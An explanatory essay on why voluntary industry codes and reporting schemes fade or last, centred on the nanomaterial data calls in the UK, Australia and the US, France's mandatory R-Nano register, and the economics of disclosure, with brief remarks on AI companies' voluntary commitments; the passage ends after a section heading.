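# Why voluntary industry codes and reporting schemes for new technologies often fade, and why some last

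## What are voluntary codes and reporting schemes, and how can one tell whether they have failed?

Under a voluntary code or reporting scheme, companies follow practices or hand over information that no law requires. Governments set up many of these schemes, and trade associations, standards bodies, campaign groups and single companies set up others. Lawyers usually call them soft law. Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term for instruments that set substantive expectations that governments cannot directly enforce.

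*Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) puts the number of voluntary environmental programmes run by governments at perhaps 200 in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union. For AI, *How soft law is used in AI governance* (Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, Brookings) reports 634 soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019. About 90 percent dated from 2017 or later, and only about 30 percent publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation.

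Some of these schemes run for decades or become standards and laws. Many others draw few firms, change little, or stop without much notice. Whether a scheme survives is a separate question from whether it works, but people often use evidence about one to answer the other.

### Five kinds of scheme

Most schemes fall under one of the headings below. The nanotechnology examples come from a survey by Claire Auplat, a business-school professor, as summarised in Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology policy making* (2013).

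- A *voluntary data call* is a request by a government or other body that firms report safety information they have no legal duty to give. The UK government made one to nanomaterial producers in 2006.
- A *code of conduct* is a published list of principles or practices that firms say they will follow. The chemical company BASF adopted one for its nanotechnology work.
- A *risk framework* is a step-by-step procedure for finding, assessing and managing the risks of a product. DuPont, another chemical company, wrote one for nanomaterials with the campaign group Environmental Defense.
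- A *public pledge* is an announcement by companies, often made beside a government, of things they will do. In 2023 leading AI companies made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing and security.
- A *certification scheme* grants a label or a listing to products or sites that meet stated criteria. Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, has some 16,000 participating businesses.

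The kinds overlap. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a data call for AI companies in order to monitor the code of conduct that came out of the G7 countries' Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. Frontier safety frameworks, which are AI companies' own risk frameworks for severe harms from their most capable models, also work partly as public pledges. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

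It also matters who wrote the scheme. A government may set the terms and invite firms to join, negotiate the terms with an industry, or have no part in the scheme. Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, compares an industry body that assesses its own programme to students who write and mark their own exam. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the same complaint about AI laboratories, which design their own commitments, define the risks and choose the evaluation criteria.

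### Why voluntary measures come first

A regulator facing a new technology often does not know enough to write a rule. In 2007, for example, nanomaterials had no firm definition, their hazards were largely unknown, and it was unclear what a rule should cover, according to Nanowerk's *Implementing successful voluntary nanotechnology environmental programs appears to be a challenge* (2007). A data call is one way to get the facts a rule would need. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI: governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

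Legislation is also slow. Marchant points to the "pacing problem", the gap between how fast a technology develops and how fast rules are made, and adds that AI falls within the remits of many agencies and that governments competing internationally hesitate to hold back an industry. Sometimes the obstacle is political. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?* observes that most voluntary environmental programmes deal with pollutants that no rule yet covers and for which legislative authority may be hard to get.

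Some firms join voluntary schemes to please customers, and some because their managers care about the issue. But in a European Commission survey that Harrison cites, roughly two thirds of industry respondents named the chance to avoid or postpone regulation as the most important benefit of voluntary environmental agreements. This motive can work in the public's favour when there is a regulatory backstop, meaning a credible prospect of binding rules or penalties if the voluntary scheme fails. Firms then have a reason to make the scheme succeed. Without a backstop, the cheapest course may be window-dressing, which means joining for appearance and changing nothing.

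There is still a serious case for voluntary measures. A government can often start a scheme by administrative action, without legislation, and its sponsors can revise it within months. Several versions can run at once, across borders. Managers know better than officials which improvements to their own plants are cheap, and a voluntary scheme lets them start with those. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment and can pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk. Even *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which is harsh on the AI laboratories' pledges, grants that the laboratories have put more into safety infrastructure than any law required. A scheme that brings only a small improvement is also worth having when the realistic alternative is to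 do nothing.

The evidence that voluntary schemes work is weaker than the argument for them. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, which drew on case studies, concluded that the environmental effectiveness of such approaches is often questionable and their economic efficiency generally low. Coglianese and Nash think the evidence supports using them only as a modest supplement to regulation. The schemes also cost public money, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent about $352 million on its voluntary programmes in 2006. A scheme can also do political harm if it leads legislators to believe that someone is already dealing with the problem.

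### Five tests of success

*Participation*, the number of firms that join, is the easiest thing to count and is usually low. The EPA's flagship Performance Track programme, which offered publicity and lighter regulation to sites that promised to do more than the law required, peaked at about 575 members in 2008, out of hundreds of thousands that could have joined.

*Coverage* is the share of the relevant firms, products or risks that a scheme reaches, and it can differ greatly from the share of firms that join. In 1991 the EPA's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. Only 13 percent of the firms it contacted agreed. Yet those roughly 1,300 firms had produced more than 60 percent of the emissions, according to Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*.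 The OECD's reporting scheme for AI shows that a long list of pledges can still omit major developers. Nineteen organisations filed reports in its first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and more than 50 had pledged to report by the time the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version in May 2026. The list of pledges included OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, a preparatory school and the Paris transit operator, but neither Anthropic nor Meta. In a scheme for advanced AI, the absence of one developer of leading models may matter more than the participation of twenty small firms.

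*Quality* concerns what members deliver. Participants in a US Department of Energy register of greenhouse gases reported reductions selectively while their total emissions rose. Often there is nothing to inspect. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report the results of their monitoring and 47 did not require monitoring. Auplat found that nanotechnology codes also lacked tools for judging whether anyone had carried them out.

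*Change in conduct* is the difference between what firms did and what they would have done without the scheme. This is the hardest test to apply, because nobody can observe the latter. *Persistence* is how long the scheme keeps running.

Coglianese and Nash treat effectiveness as the number of participants multiplied by the average effect on each. If either number is close to zero, the scheme will have little effect overall.

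Suppose 600 firms make a solvent, and a trade body starts a safety code. Thirty firms join, all of them already careful. Before the code, they averaged one spill a year each, against four at the other 570. Ten years later, the members have filed every report on time, and the averages are still one and four. The code does well on quality and persistence. It does badly on participation, with only 5 percent of firms, though its coverage may be respectable if those firms are large. It has had no effect on conduct, because members spill as often as they did before it, although the trade body could truthfully announce that they have 75 percent fewer spills than non-members.

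Suppose a different code signs up thirty careless firms, cuts each firm's spills from four a year to two, and closes after three years. It has prevented 180 spills, but anyone who judges schemes by their survival will count it as a failure.

The tests can also conflict. Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox" in which the programmes with the most valuable rewards tend to attract the fewest members, because governments attach strict entry conditions to those rewards.

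### Why members and non-members make a poor comparison

The solvent makers' announcement misleads because of self-selection. Firms choose whether to join, so members may already have differed from non-members. Performance Track had the same problem. The EPA credited the programme with cuts in pollution but never collected figures on trends at non-member sites, so it could not show that membership had caused the cuts. Coglianese and Nash compared members with similar non-member sites and found the members no more responsible, as they recount in The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs*. The members differed in being "extroverts", with a stronger taste for community outreach.

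Self-selection can also make a scheme look worse than it is. A lax scheme may attract the firms with the most to hide, which economists call adverse selection. Harrison recalls a dispute over the energy-saving programmes of the 1970s, in which one evaluator argued that the people who joined had the most to gain and would have done less to save energy than non-members without the programme. If so, comparing the two groups would understate the programme's benefit. Harrison thinks this applies mainly where a programme pays subsidies. Where the reward is public recognition, firms that have already made the improvement are the most likely to join.

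The 33/50 programme shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 55 percent between 1988 and 1995, and many people, including the EPA, cited the programme as a success. Harrison then subtracted, step by step, the reductions that the programme could not have caused.

| Reductions counted, up to 1995 | Against 1988 releases | Against 1990 releases |
|---|---|---|
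| All reductions since 1988 | 55% | – |
| Only those after the programme began | 40% | 47% |
| Of these, only those by members | 27% | 32% |
| Of these, only the members' cuts beyond the non-members' rate | 9% | 11% |

The last row is based on the difference between members, who cut their releases by 55 percent from 1990 to 1995, and non-members, who cut theirs by 36 percent. This difference of 19 percentage points applies only to the members' share of releases, so it amounts to 11 percent of all releases in 1990. Harrison considers even that an upper estimate, because firms already planning deep cuts had good reason to join. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, also required firms to phase out two of the chemicals, which accounted for 27 percent of the reductions after 1990.

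Vidovic and Khanna tried to avoid self-selection between companies by studying 2,034 plants belonging to 197 parent companies that had all joined 33/50. They compared plants that had made their own commitment to the EPA with plants that had not, using emissions figures that plants must report by law, so plants could not choose to disclose only good news. Bigger polluters were more likely to commit, but commitment was not associated with an additional fall in emissions. An earlier study by Bi and Khanna, which also included plants whose parent companies had not joined, found a significant decline. The two results may be compatible, because if a parent company that joined pressed all its plants to cut emissions, a comparison among those plants would miss the effect. A fair reading is that 33/50 achieved between nothing and a fifth of what its supporters claimed.

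When a scheme stands in for a law, it should also be compared with that law. Harrison notes that advocates tend to count any improvement on the present as a success for a voluntary programme, while critics hold regulation to a standard of full compliance and economic efficiency. If the two are real alternatives, both should be judged by what they would deliver in practice.

### Four ways a scheme can end up

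A scheme *lapses* when its sponsor stops running it. For example, the EPA closed Performance Track in 2009. But it also closed 33/50 in 1996 after declaring the target met, so a lapse alone is weak evidence of whether a scheme worked.

Others *survive in name only*. The text or the membership list remains, but nobody reports, checks or revises anything. South Korea's "robot ethics charter" comes close to this. The government began it in 2007, and twelve years later Marchant still listed it among the early measures for governing AI, while noting that no final version had appeared online.

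*Consolidation* means that one of several tools becomes the accepted reference for an industry, often as a formal standard. The remaining outcome is *replacement by law*, which can be a success for a scheme that its makers meant to be temporary. The AI companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 said they intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, whose work Nanowerk reported in 2007, advised governments to make any voluntary nanomaterial programme compulsory within three years.

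Britain's voluntary code for internet-connected household devices went through both consolidation and replacement. The government published it in October 2018, with thirteen guidelines for manufacturers. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned it into a technical standard in February 2019, and by May the government was consulting on making three of the guidelines compulsory. To justify this, the UK government's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* (2020) cited a review of 331 manufacturers, over 90 percent of which lacked a comprehensive programme for receiving reports of security flaws. That review dates from 2018, the year the code came out, so the figure reflects conditions at the start more than the code's effect. Ministers proposed to replace part of the code less than seven months after publishing it, too soon to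 learn whether it would have changed much by itself. Since 29 April 2024, according to the UK government's *Secure by design*, manufacturers have had to meet baseline requirements that derive from the code and the ETSI standard.

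## What happened when governments asked nanomaterial makers to report voluntarily?

Between 2006 and 2009, Britain, Australia and the United States each asked companies to report voluntarily on their nanomaterials, and each received little information. Manufactured nanomaterials are engineered at the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre, where familiar materials such as carbon, silver and titanium dioxide can acquire new electrical, optical or chemical properties. According to *Nanotechnology* (2010), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, their risks were uncertain because toxicity could change with small differences in a particle's size or method of manufacture, and scientists had no models for predicting those changes.

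### The British scheme

The UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) launched its Voluntary Reporting Scheme in September 2006 as a two-year trial. It wanted to learn enough about different nanomaterials to decide what controls they needed. The scheme asked only for data that participants already held. Defra (2006) said in its response to a public consultation that it was interested in "free" nanomaterials, meaning those not fixed in a solid, that measured up to 200 nanometres in at least two dimensions. The scheme set no minimum production volume, and universities could report as well as manufacturers, importers and users.

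Defra tried to make reporting easy. The form was long, but participants could fill in whichever fields they liked, reuse a form prepared for another government, or report through a trade association. Many consultation respondents had warned that firms would not hand over data that might help their competitors, so Defra promised to keep submissions confidential and publish only general quarterly summaries.

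Some respondents wanted a compulsory scheme from the start because they doubted that a representative set of firms would volunteer. Defra replied that it did not have enough evidence to justify compulsion. But its two main sources of that evidence were the voluntary scheme and government-funded research, so companies that did not take part delayed the case for compelling them, intentionally or not.

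Defra had received nine submissions by July 2007, ten months into the scheme. In *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, the lawyer Lynn Bergeson (2008) noted that it still had nine in May 2008, seven from industry and two from academia. Defra then helped to pay for a telephone survey of companies and researchers, and offered advice or a site visit to any that wanted to report. The total rose to 11 in the next quarterly update and ended at 13, with 11 from industry and two from academia. The offer of help may have brought in the last few, although the two-year trial was also nearing its end. Fifteen companies and trade associations had answered the consultation about the scheme, four more than the number of industry submissions. The government did not continue the scheme after the trial.

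Australia's chemicals regulator had no more success with its two voluntary requests. In February 2006 it asked firms for the names, formulas and quantities of the nanomaterials they made or imported, but not for toxicity data. Companies reported 21 types of nanomaterial, 17 of them on sale. In October 2008 it asked firms what toxicity data they held, but did not ask for the data. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) described the results as limited. By early 2010 the regulator was consulting on whether to put nanoscale versions of existing chemicals through its compulsory review for new chemicals.

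### The American programme

The EPA held its first public meeting on a voluntary programme in June 2005 and launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) describes the programme's two parts. In the basic part, companies had six months to send in what they already knew about their nanomaterials: physical and chemical properties, hazards, exposure, uses and safety practices. In the in-depth part, companies would work with the EPA on a plan to test representative materials and would sponsor the tests.

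The EPA publicised the programme widely, so a lack of publicity does not explain the result. It contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations by letter, by telephone and in meetings, and its staff presented the programme at more than 30 conferences and other gatherings. According to Nanowerk, the agency expected 240 submissions from 180 companies in the basic part and 15 participants in the in-depth part. It based this forecast on an estimate that more than 600 companies were making or applying nanotechnology in 2005.

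When the six months ended in July 2008, 16 companies and trade associations had reported on 91 nanomaterials. The EPA kept the programme open, and by 8 December 29 participants had reported on 123 materials. The final figures in GAO's report are 31 companies and 132 materials. The EPA therefore attracted about one in six of the companies it expected.

Four companies volunteered for the in-depth part: SouthWest NanoTechnologies, Swan Chemicals, Unidym and Selah Technologies. The materials they offered were carbon nanotubes and one carbon nanoparticle. BASF, Dow, DuPont and General Electric joined only the basic part. Sending in existing information takes a large company some staff time and perhaps means giving up some secrecy. Sponsoring tests is more expensive and may also reveal problems with a product the company already sells.

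The EPA closed the programme in December 2009 because of the limited response, according to its inspector general's report, *EPA Needs to Manage Nanomaterial Risks More Effectively* (2011).

### How much of the market the reports covered

The EPA also tried to estimate the programme's coverage. No complete list of nanomaterials on the US market existed, so it combined two public databases, Nanowerk's catalogue of nanomaterials for sale and the Wilson Center's inventory of consumer products whose makers appeared to claim that they contained nanomaterials. The Wilson Center is a research institute in Washington.

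The EPA limited this comparison to "existing" chemicals, meaning those with the same molecular identity as a substance already on the official US inventory. This excluded carbon nanotubes, which the agency treated as new chemicals. It considered an existing chemical commercially relevant if the Nanowerk catalogue listed at least five product forms of it, or if at least one product in the Wilson Center's inventory seemed to contain it. Including the companies' own reports, it counted about 91 such chemicals.

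Companies included 28 of the 91 chemicals in their submissions to the programme. They reported 15 of these as being in commercial production and the other 13 as being only in research and development.

The EPA also estimated that companies had left out approximately 90 percent of the different nanomaterials likely to be on sale, which is the source of the often-repeated figure that the programme covered about 10 percent. This figure is lower than the 31 percent of chemicals covered (28 out of 91) because one chemical can come in several forms, each counted as a separate nanomaterial. For example, the EPA treated titanium dioxide particles of 10 nanometres and of 20 nanometres, with the same crystal structure, as one chemical but two nanomaterials. A chemical counted as covered if companies reported even one of its forms.

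If a market has ten chemicals, each sold in ten nanoscale forms, and companies report one form each of three chemicals, they cover 30 percent of the chemicals but only 3 percent of the nanomaterials.

| What is counted | Reported | Estimated total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chemicals at the nanoscale, including those in research | 34 | 234 | 15% |
| Commercially relevant existing chemicals | 28 | 91 | 31% |
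| The same, counting only those reported as in commercial production | 15 | 91 | 16% |
| Individual nanomaterials | 123 | more than 1,800 | under 7% |

The last row comes from *Nano Confessions*, Richard Denison's blog post on the EPA's interim report. Denison, a scientist at the US campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, compared the 123 materials reported by December 2008 with the number the EPA thought were on sale. Even the 7 percent figure overstates coverage, because many of the 123 were research materials. The other rows use submissions received by 1 September 2008, so the programme's final coverage may have been slightly higher.

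The count of individual materials is more relevant for judging risk if toxicity depends on size and shape. It may overstate the problem if many forms behave alike, which is why the EPA hoped to sort them into groups.

These totals are all rough. The databases included cosmetics and pesticides, which the relevant US chemicals law does not cover, and materials that only foreign firms made. They also missed products whose makers did not advertise any nanomaterial content. The threshold of five product forms was a working assumption, and the EPA invited comments on it. Other assumptions would change the percentages, but only very different ones would show that the programme had reached most of the market.

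The submissions also lacked much of what the EPA most needed. Companies mostly described their materials' uses, physical properties and handling by staff. Very few supplied studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment. The EPA also couldn't tell whether each company had reported all of its nanomaterials. A company with one well-studied product and three unstudied ones could report only the first and still be listed as a participant.

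### Was it a success?

The EPA had some grounds for concluding in January 2009 that the programme "can be considered successful". It said it had obtained valuable data that it could not otherwise have had within a year, including information on companies' safety practices and on materials still in research. The submissions included 12 of the 14 nanomaterials that the OECD had chosen for an international testing programme, so the EPA had at least heard about most of the materials that governments considered important. The programme also helped it find several companies that had not filed legally required notices for their carbon nanotubes and similar materials.

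The same report listed the gaps in coverage and in safety data, and concluded that most companies "are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". The Environmental Defense Fund used these admissions to criticize the program in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009). It said companies had supplied toxicity and environmental data for at most a few percent of the nanomaterials, and had kept much of the rest from the public by claiming it was confidential business information. Denison accused the EPA of having "squandered precious time".

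The Environmental Defense Fund was not a neutral observer, since Denison had sat on the committee that advised the EPA on the programme. But the committee's advice counts in Denison's favour. By Denison's account, its diverse members urged the EPA in 2005 to start writing compulsory reporting rules alongside any voluntary programme, as a backstop, and to limit the basic part to six months. The EPA did neither, so companies that ignored the invitation in 2008 had no particular reason to expect a rule the following year.

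GAO gave a more measured assessment in 2010. It accepted that the programme had produced useful information about some nanomaterials, but pointed out that the missing exposure and toxicity data were two of the main things the EPA had said it needed to assess risk. GAO also reported that the EPA had concluded from the low response that most companies were not inclined to supply information voluntarily, though the EPA's own conclusion concerned only testing.

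The EPA's verdict is defensible if the alternative was to learn nothing in 2008. It is much harder to defend when the results are compared with the agency's own forecast, or with the programme's purpose, which was to provide a firmer scientific basis for regulation. The programme's most useful finding may have been that a voluntary request for data would not fill the gaps without a mandatory rule behind it.

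The EPA's own mandatory scheme offers a better comparison. US law already required companies to notify the agency before they made a *new* chemical. The EPA received more than 50 such notices for nanoscale materials between January 2005 and its interim report, and more than 120 by the end of 2011. These notices gave it some power over what the companies did next. In 2008, for example, it reached agreements with a maker of carbon nanotubes that required the company to limit exposure and releases and to carry out tests. In the voluntary programme, the EPA was still waiting to begin discussions about testing with its four volunteers.

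This legal duty left a large gap because the EPA did not treat a nanoscale version of an existing chemical as new. A company could make nanoscale titanium dioxide, with different properties and perhaps different risks from the ordinary form, without telling anyone. The voluntary programme was supposed to help fill that gap.

Making reporting mandatory took far longer than the voluntary programme had lasted. In 2010 the EPA planned to propose a rule requiring companies to report production volumes, manufacturing methods, exposure and any existing safety studies. According to GAO, EPA officials and others warned that an exemption for small manufacturers might excuse many of the start-ups that made nanomaterials. GAO also noted that the planned rule would not require companies to update their reports. At the end of 2011 the proposal was still awaiting approval from the Office of Management and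 Budget, the White House office that reviews federal rules, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General.

The EPA did not issue a final reporting rule until 2017, more than seven years after the voluntary programme closed. The programme contributed to the delay, since the EPA could have begun drafting a rule in 2005, but most of the delay came after the programme closed.

### What changed when France made reporting compulsory

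France instead made reporting mandatory. A 2010 law requires every business that makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form to declare it annually to R-Nano, a national register that opened in 2013. The requirement covers distributors that supply professional users, but not shops' sales to consumers. The French agency for food, environmental and occupational health and safety (ANSES) manages the register.

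R-Nano has received far more declarations than the voluntary schemes did. It received 3,409 in 2013, 10,417 in 2014 and 14,584 in 2015, according to Bergeson and Hutton's *French Ministry Publishes Report on Nanomaterial Registrations Received in 2015*. In the latest round, which closed at the end of May 2025, it received 9,799, up from 8,585 the year before, according to *Rapport R-nano 2025* (2026).

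| Year | Declarations | French entities that filed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3,409 | about 670 |
| 2014 | 10,417 | 1,490 |
| 2015 | 14,584 | 1,518 |
| 2020 | 10,871 | 1,195 |
| 2024 | 8,585 | 1,096 |
| 2025 | 9,799 | 1,092 |

More than twice as many French entities filed in the second year as in the first. Some may have been new to the business, but many had probably missed or ignored the first deadline, even though the law required them to file. The first-year figure of about 670 comes from Le Quotidien du Médecin's *1er recensement des nanoparticules*, and the later figures come from the annual reports on the register.

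Comparing France's 14,584 declarations with Britain's 13 submissions exaggerates the effect of compulsion, because most of the French entities that file are distributors, and the register counts a material again each time a business passes it on. Suppose a manufacturer sells one grade of nanoscale silica to three wholesalers, and each wholesaler sells it to four dealers who supply workshops. If each handles more than 100 grams, all 16 businesses must file a declaration every year. In 2025, 92 percent of declarations drew on data from a supplier's declaration. The British and American schemes neither asked for repeat filings each year nor tried to trace each sale.

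The number of declarations can also rise without many more businesses taking part. Between 2014 and 2015, declarations grew by 40 percent, while the number of French entities filing them grew by only 2 percent.

Counting substances avoids most of this duplication. In 2024 the French declarations covered 210 categories of substance, grouped by chemical identity, according to the French ecology ministry's *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l'état nanoparticulaire* (2025). The 123 materials reported to the EPA by December 2008 were based on 58 chemicals. The two counts are sixteen years apart and use different grouping rules, so the comparison is rough. But the American programme received reports of far fewer substances, even though the US economy is several times larger than France's.

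France's low threshold also matters, because REACH, the European Union's general chemicals law, requires registration only from one tonne a year. In 2024, 71 percent of the French declarations that gave a quantity produced or imported were for less than one tonne. A compulsory scheme with a high threshold or a broad exemption for small firms could still miss much of what a regulator wants to know.

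Mandatory reporting did much less to improve the quality of the data. ANSES analysed the 52,000 declarations filed from 2013 to 2017 and reported in *Nanomaterials* (2020) that 90 percent of the data describing the materials, such as particle size, surface area and surface charge, were unusable. Without particle size or surface area, it is hard to tell one form of a substance from another. Only 10 percent of the declarations gave correct information about how people used the material.

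ANSES put much of the blame on concessions the government had made to help companies when the register opened. The form allowed them to write "information unavailable" for details of a substance's identity and "not applicable" for its uses. Poor data then spread down the supply chain. To save work, a distributor can enter its supplier's declaration number and have the system copy the supplier's data, so one incomplete declaration by a manufacturer can lead to dozens of others with the same gaps. Foreign suppliers are a particular problem because French law does not oblige them to declare anything. Some create entries to help their French customers, but often leave them incomplete.

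In 2022 the government removed the form's "information unavailable" option for businesses at the top of the supply chain, and French importers can no longer excuse missing data by saying that a supplier did not provide them. According to *Rapport R-nano 2025*, it will take several years of declarations to tell whether this has improved the data. In 2025 ANSES was still recommending simpler declarations, an end to exemptions, and better and more complete data.

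These repairs are slow, but they show an advantage of a legal duty. When the French authorities found that the data were poor, they could change what companies had to file the following year. They can also send inspectors, whereas Defra could only telephone companies and offer to help. In June 2025, a year after an earlier visit, officials visited a Toyo Ink plant near Rouen to check whether it was following the nanomaterial rules (Inspection des installations classées, 2025).

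The register has had some practical use despite its faults. French health and safety bodies have requested its data more than 28 times, for example to study construction workers' exposure to titanium dioxide. The public sees much less, because quantities, trade names, customers' identities and most details of a substance are automatically confidential. The chemical name and uses are public unless the company obtains an exception. Making reporting mandatory therefore did not settle the conflict between commercial secrecy and public information that had troubled the voluntary schemes.

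The French register has not filled the gap in toxicity data either, which was among the American programme's worst failings. The annual declaration covers each substance's identity, quantity and use. French law also lets the authorities demand toxicity and exposure data from any business that files, but by January 2026, after thirteen rounds of declarations, they had never used that power. The register records between 300,000 and 400,000 tonnes of nanomaterials a year, yet the number of workers who may be exposed to them remains undetermined, according to Santé publique France's *Report on the EpiNano National Program*.

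## Why do firms keep safety information to themselves, and when do they report it?

According to a well-known economic argument, the voluntary requests for nanomaterial data should have succeeded. If customers, insurers and regulators assume the worst about any company that keeps quiet, every company with something better than the worst to report gains by reporting it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Economists call this "unraveling" because companies leave the silent group in turn, starting with the safest.

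Yet Britain's request brought in 13 submissions, and the American one attracted about a sixth of the companies the EPA expected. The argument depends on conditions that the nanomaterial schemes did not meet.

### How silence should unravel

In a hypothetical market for industrial coatings, every product has a safety score from 0 (most dangerous) to 100 (safest), and companies are spread evenly across that range. Each company knows its product's score and can prove it for free. Customers cannot see the scores, so they pay each company according to the score they expect its product to have.

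If every company keeps quiet, customers expect the average score, 50. Every company above 50 then loses money by staying silent, so these companies publish their scores. Customers can now tell that a silent company scores between 0 and 50, so they lower their expectation to 25. That gives companies between 25 and 50 a reason to publish too. The expectation falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and in the end only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing.

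*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review that concentrates on health care, education and finance, found that unraveling often does not occur in practice. It also describes early schemes that gave good producers a reason to come forward. From 1894 the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, set up by American fire insurers, tested electrical devices for a fee and reported on their safety, so the maker of a safe device could show buyers someone else's test result. A company that reported to Defra got no such advantage, because Defra kept the submissions confidential and customers could not tell a good submission from a bad one.

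Staying silent also does a firm no harm if its customers do not notice. A customer who has never heard of the OECD's reporting scheme for AI, for example, will conclude nothing from a developer's absence from it.

### When reporting is costly

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unraveling also stops partway if reporting is costly. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) summarises that result and the later work on disclosure.

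In the coatings market, let the cost of reporting be *k*, measured in the same units as the safety score. A company with score *t* that reports ends up with *t* − *k*. If every company below *t* stays silent, customers expect a silent company to score *t*/2, the average of that group. The company on the borderline does equally well either way:

*t* − *k* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*k*

All companies below 2*k* therefore stay silent. If reporting costs 10, a fifth of the market stays silent. If it costs 40, four fifths do, and at 50 or more nobody reports.

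If reporting costs 40, a company that scores 79 keeps quiet even though it is safer than most of its competitors. Reporting would leave it with 39, whereas customers will treat it as a 40 if it says nothing. Silence is then weak evidence of danger, because many silent companies are fairly safe.

### When outsiders cannot tell who has data

Ronald Dye described another obstacle in 1985, which applies even if reporting is free. Some companies have never tested their products and have nothing to disclose. If customers cannot tell these companies from the ones hiding bad results, they cannot assume the worst about every company that reports nothing, so a company with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for one that never tested.

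The coatings market shows how large this effect can be. Let *q* be the share of companies that have tested their product. Customers expect an untested company to score 50. The silent group consists of the untested companies and the tested ones with scores below some cut-off *v*. At the cut-off, a company's true score equals what customers expect of a silent company:

*v* = [50(1 − *q*) + *q*(*v*/100)(*v*/2)] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *q*(*v*/100)]

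Solving for *v* gives 100 × [√(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)] ÷ *q*, which produces these results.

| Companies that have tested | Tested companies stay silent if they score below | Share of all companies that report |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 20% | 47 | 11% |

The bottom row is probably closest to the nanomaterials market of 2008. Nobody knows how many companies had toxicity data, but very few participants in the American programme supplied any, so outsiders had little reason to suspect that a company that reported none was hiding bad results.

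A regulator can reduce this problem by asking companies to state whether they hold data that they do not want to share. Defra adopted this idea after its consultation. But only companies that filed a report would see the question, and almost none filed one.

### What a report cost a nanomaterial company

Part of the burden of reporting was staff time. *US EPA Asks Nanomaterial Firms to Submit Hazard and Exposure Data* (2008), a client briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, reports the EPA's estimate that a typical company would need 150 hours per material to understand the programme, gather its information and prepare a submission. For a company with ten materials, this is most of a year's work for one employee. EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* lists the request's eighteen headings, which ranged from the company's name to dozens of physical properties,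 the disposal of used gloves, and the number of people outside the workforce who might be exposed. Companies could leave out information they did not have, but staff still had to find out what the company knew.

One respondent to the British consultation thought the length of the list might put companies off, and suggested splitting it into core and desirable data. Asseyer and Weksler's model gives some theoretical support for asking for less, although it concerns the precision of certificates rather than the length of forms. In the model, a profit-maximising certifier offers a very precise test at a price that only some sellers will pay. A regulator can get more information to buyers with a coarser test that more sellers take and publish. Asseyer and Weksler point out that Energy Star, which has only a few grades, covers 96 percent of the US dishwasher market, while only about half of US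 municipal bonds carry a credit rating, which has around twenty grades. These examples are consistent with the model but don't test it, because dishwashers and bonds differ in many other ways.

Reporting also risked exposing trade secrets. Several respondents told Defra that a material's intended use was particularly sensitive, and several suggested that a third party such as a trade association should collect the data. Two others suspected that companies would use commercial sensitivity as an excuse to report selectively. Governments can reduce the risk of exposure by promising confidentiality, but then companies get no public credit for a good report. In 2007, OECD governments were discussing wider confidentiality as a way to attract more companies. Denison argued in *Comments on EPA's "Concept Paper for the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program"* (2007) that this would defeat one of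 the schemes' original aims, building public trust.

The legal risk may have mattered more than either. WilmerHale warned that a submission could show that a company had broken the law, most likely by making a "new" chemical without notifying the EPA. Many companies could not be sure whether their material counted as new. The agency could impose large fines, stop production and seize products, even from customers. During the programme's development, companies asked for reduced penalties or a "safe harbor" for violations their submissions might disclose, but the EPA refused. Its enforcement lawyers also attended the last public meeting about the programme. WilmerHale advised any company thinking of taking part to audit its own compliance first, and the EPA did later find missing notices through the programme.

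Companies also had to consider how reporting might affect future regulation. WilmerHale thought a poor response might lead to a compulsory rule, action by Congress or more local laws like the one in Berkeley, California, so companies as a group had good reason to take part. But a single company's report would hardly change the odds, and that company would bear all the cost and legal risk of filing it. It could instead free ride, benefiting from other companies' reports without filing its own. Denison wrote that companies had "every incentive to hang back and wait to see who will go first", especially when there was no deadline. The first to report would attract more scrutiny from officials and the public.

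### Why a company may prefer not to know

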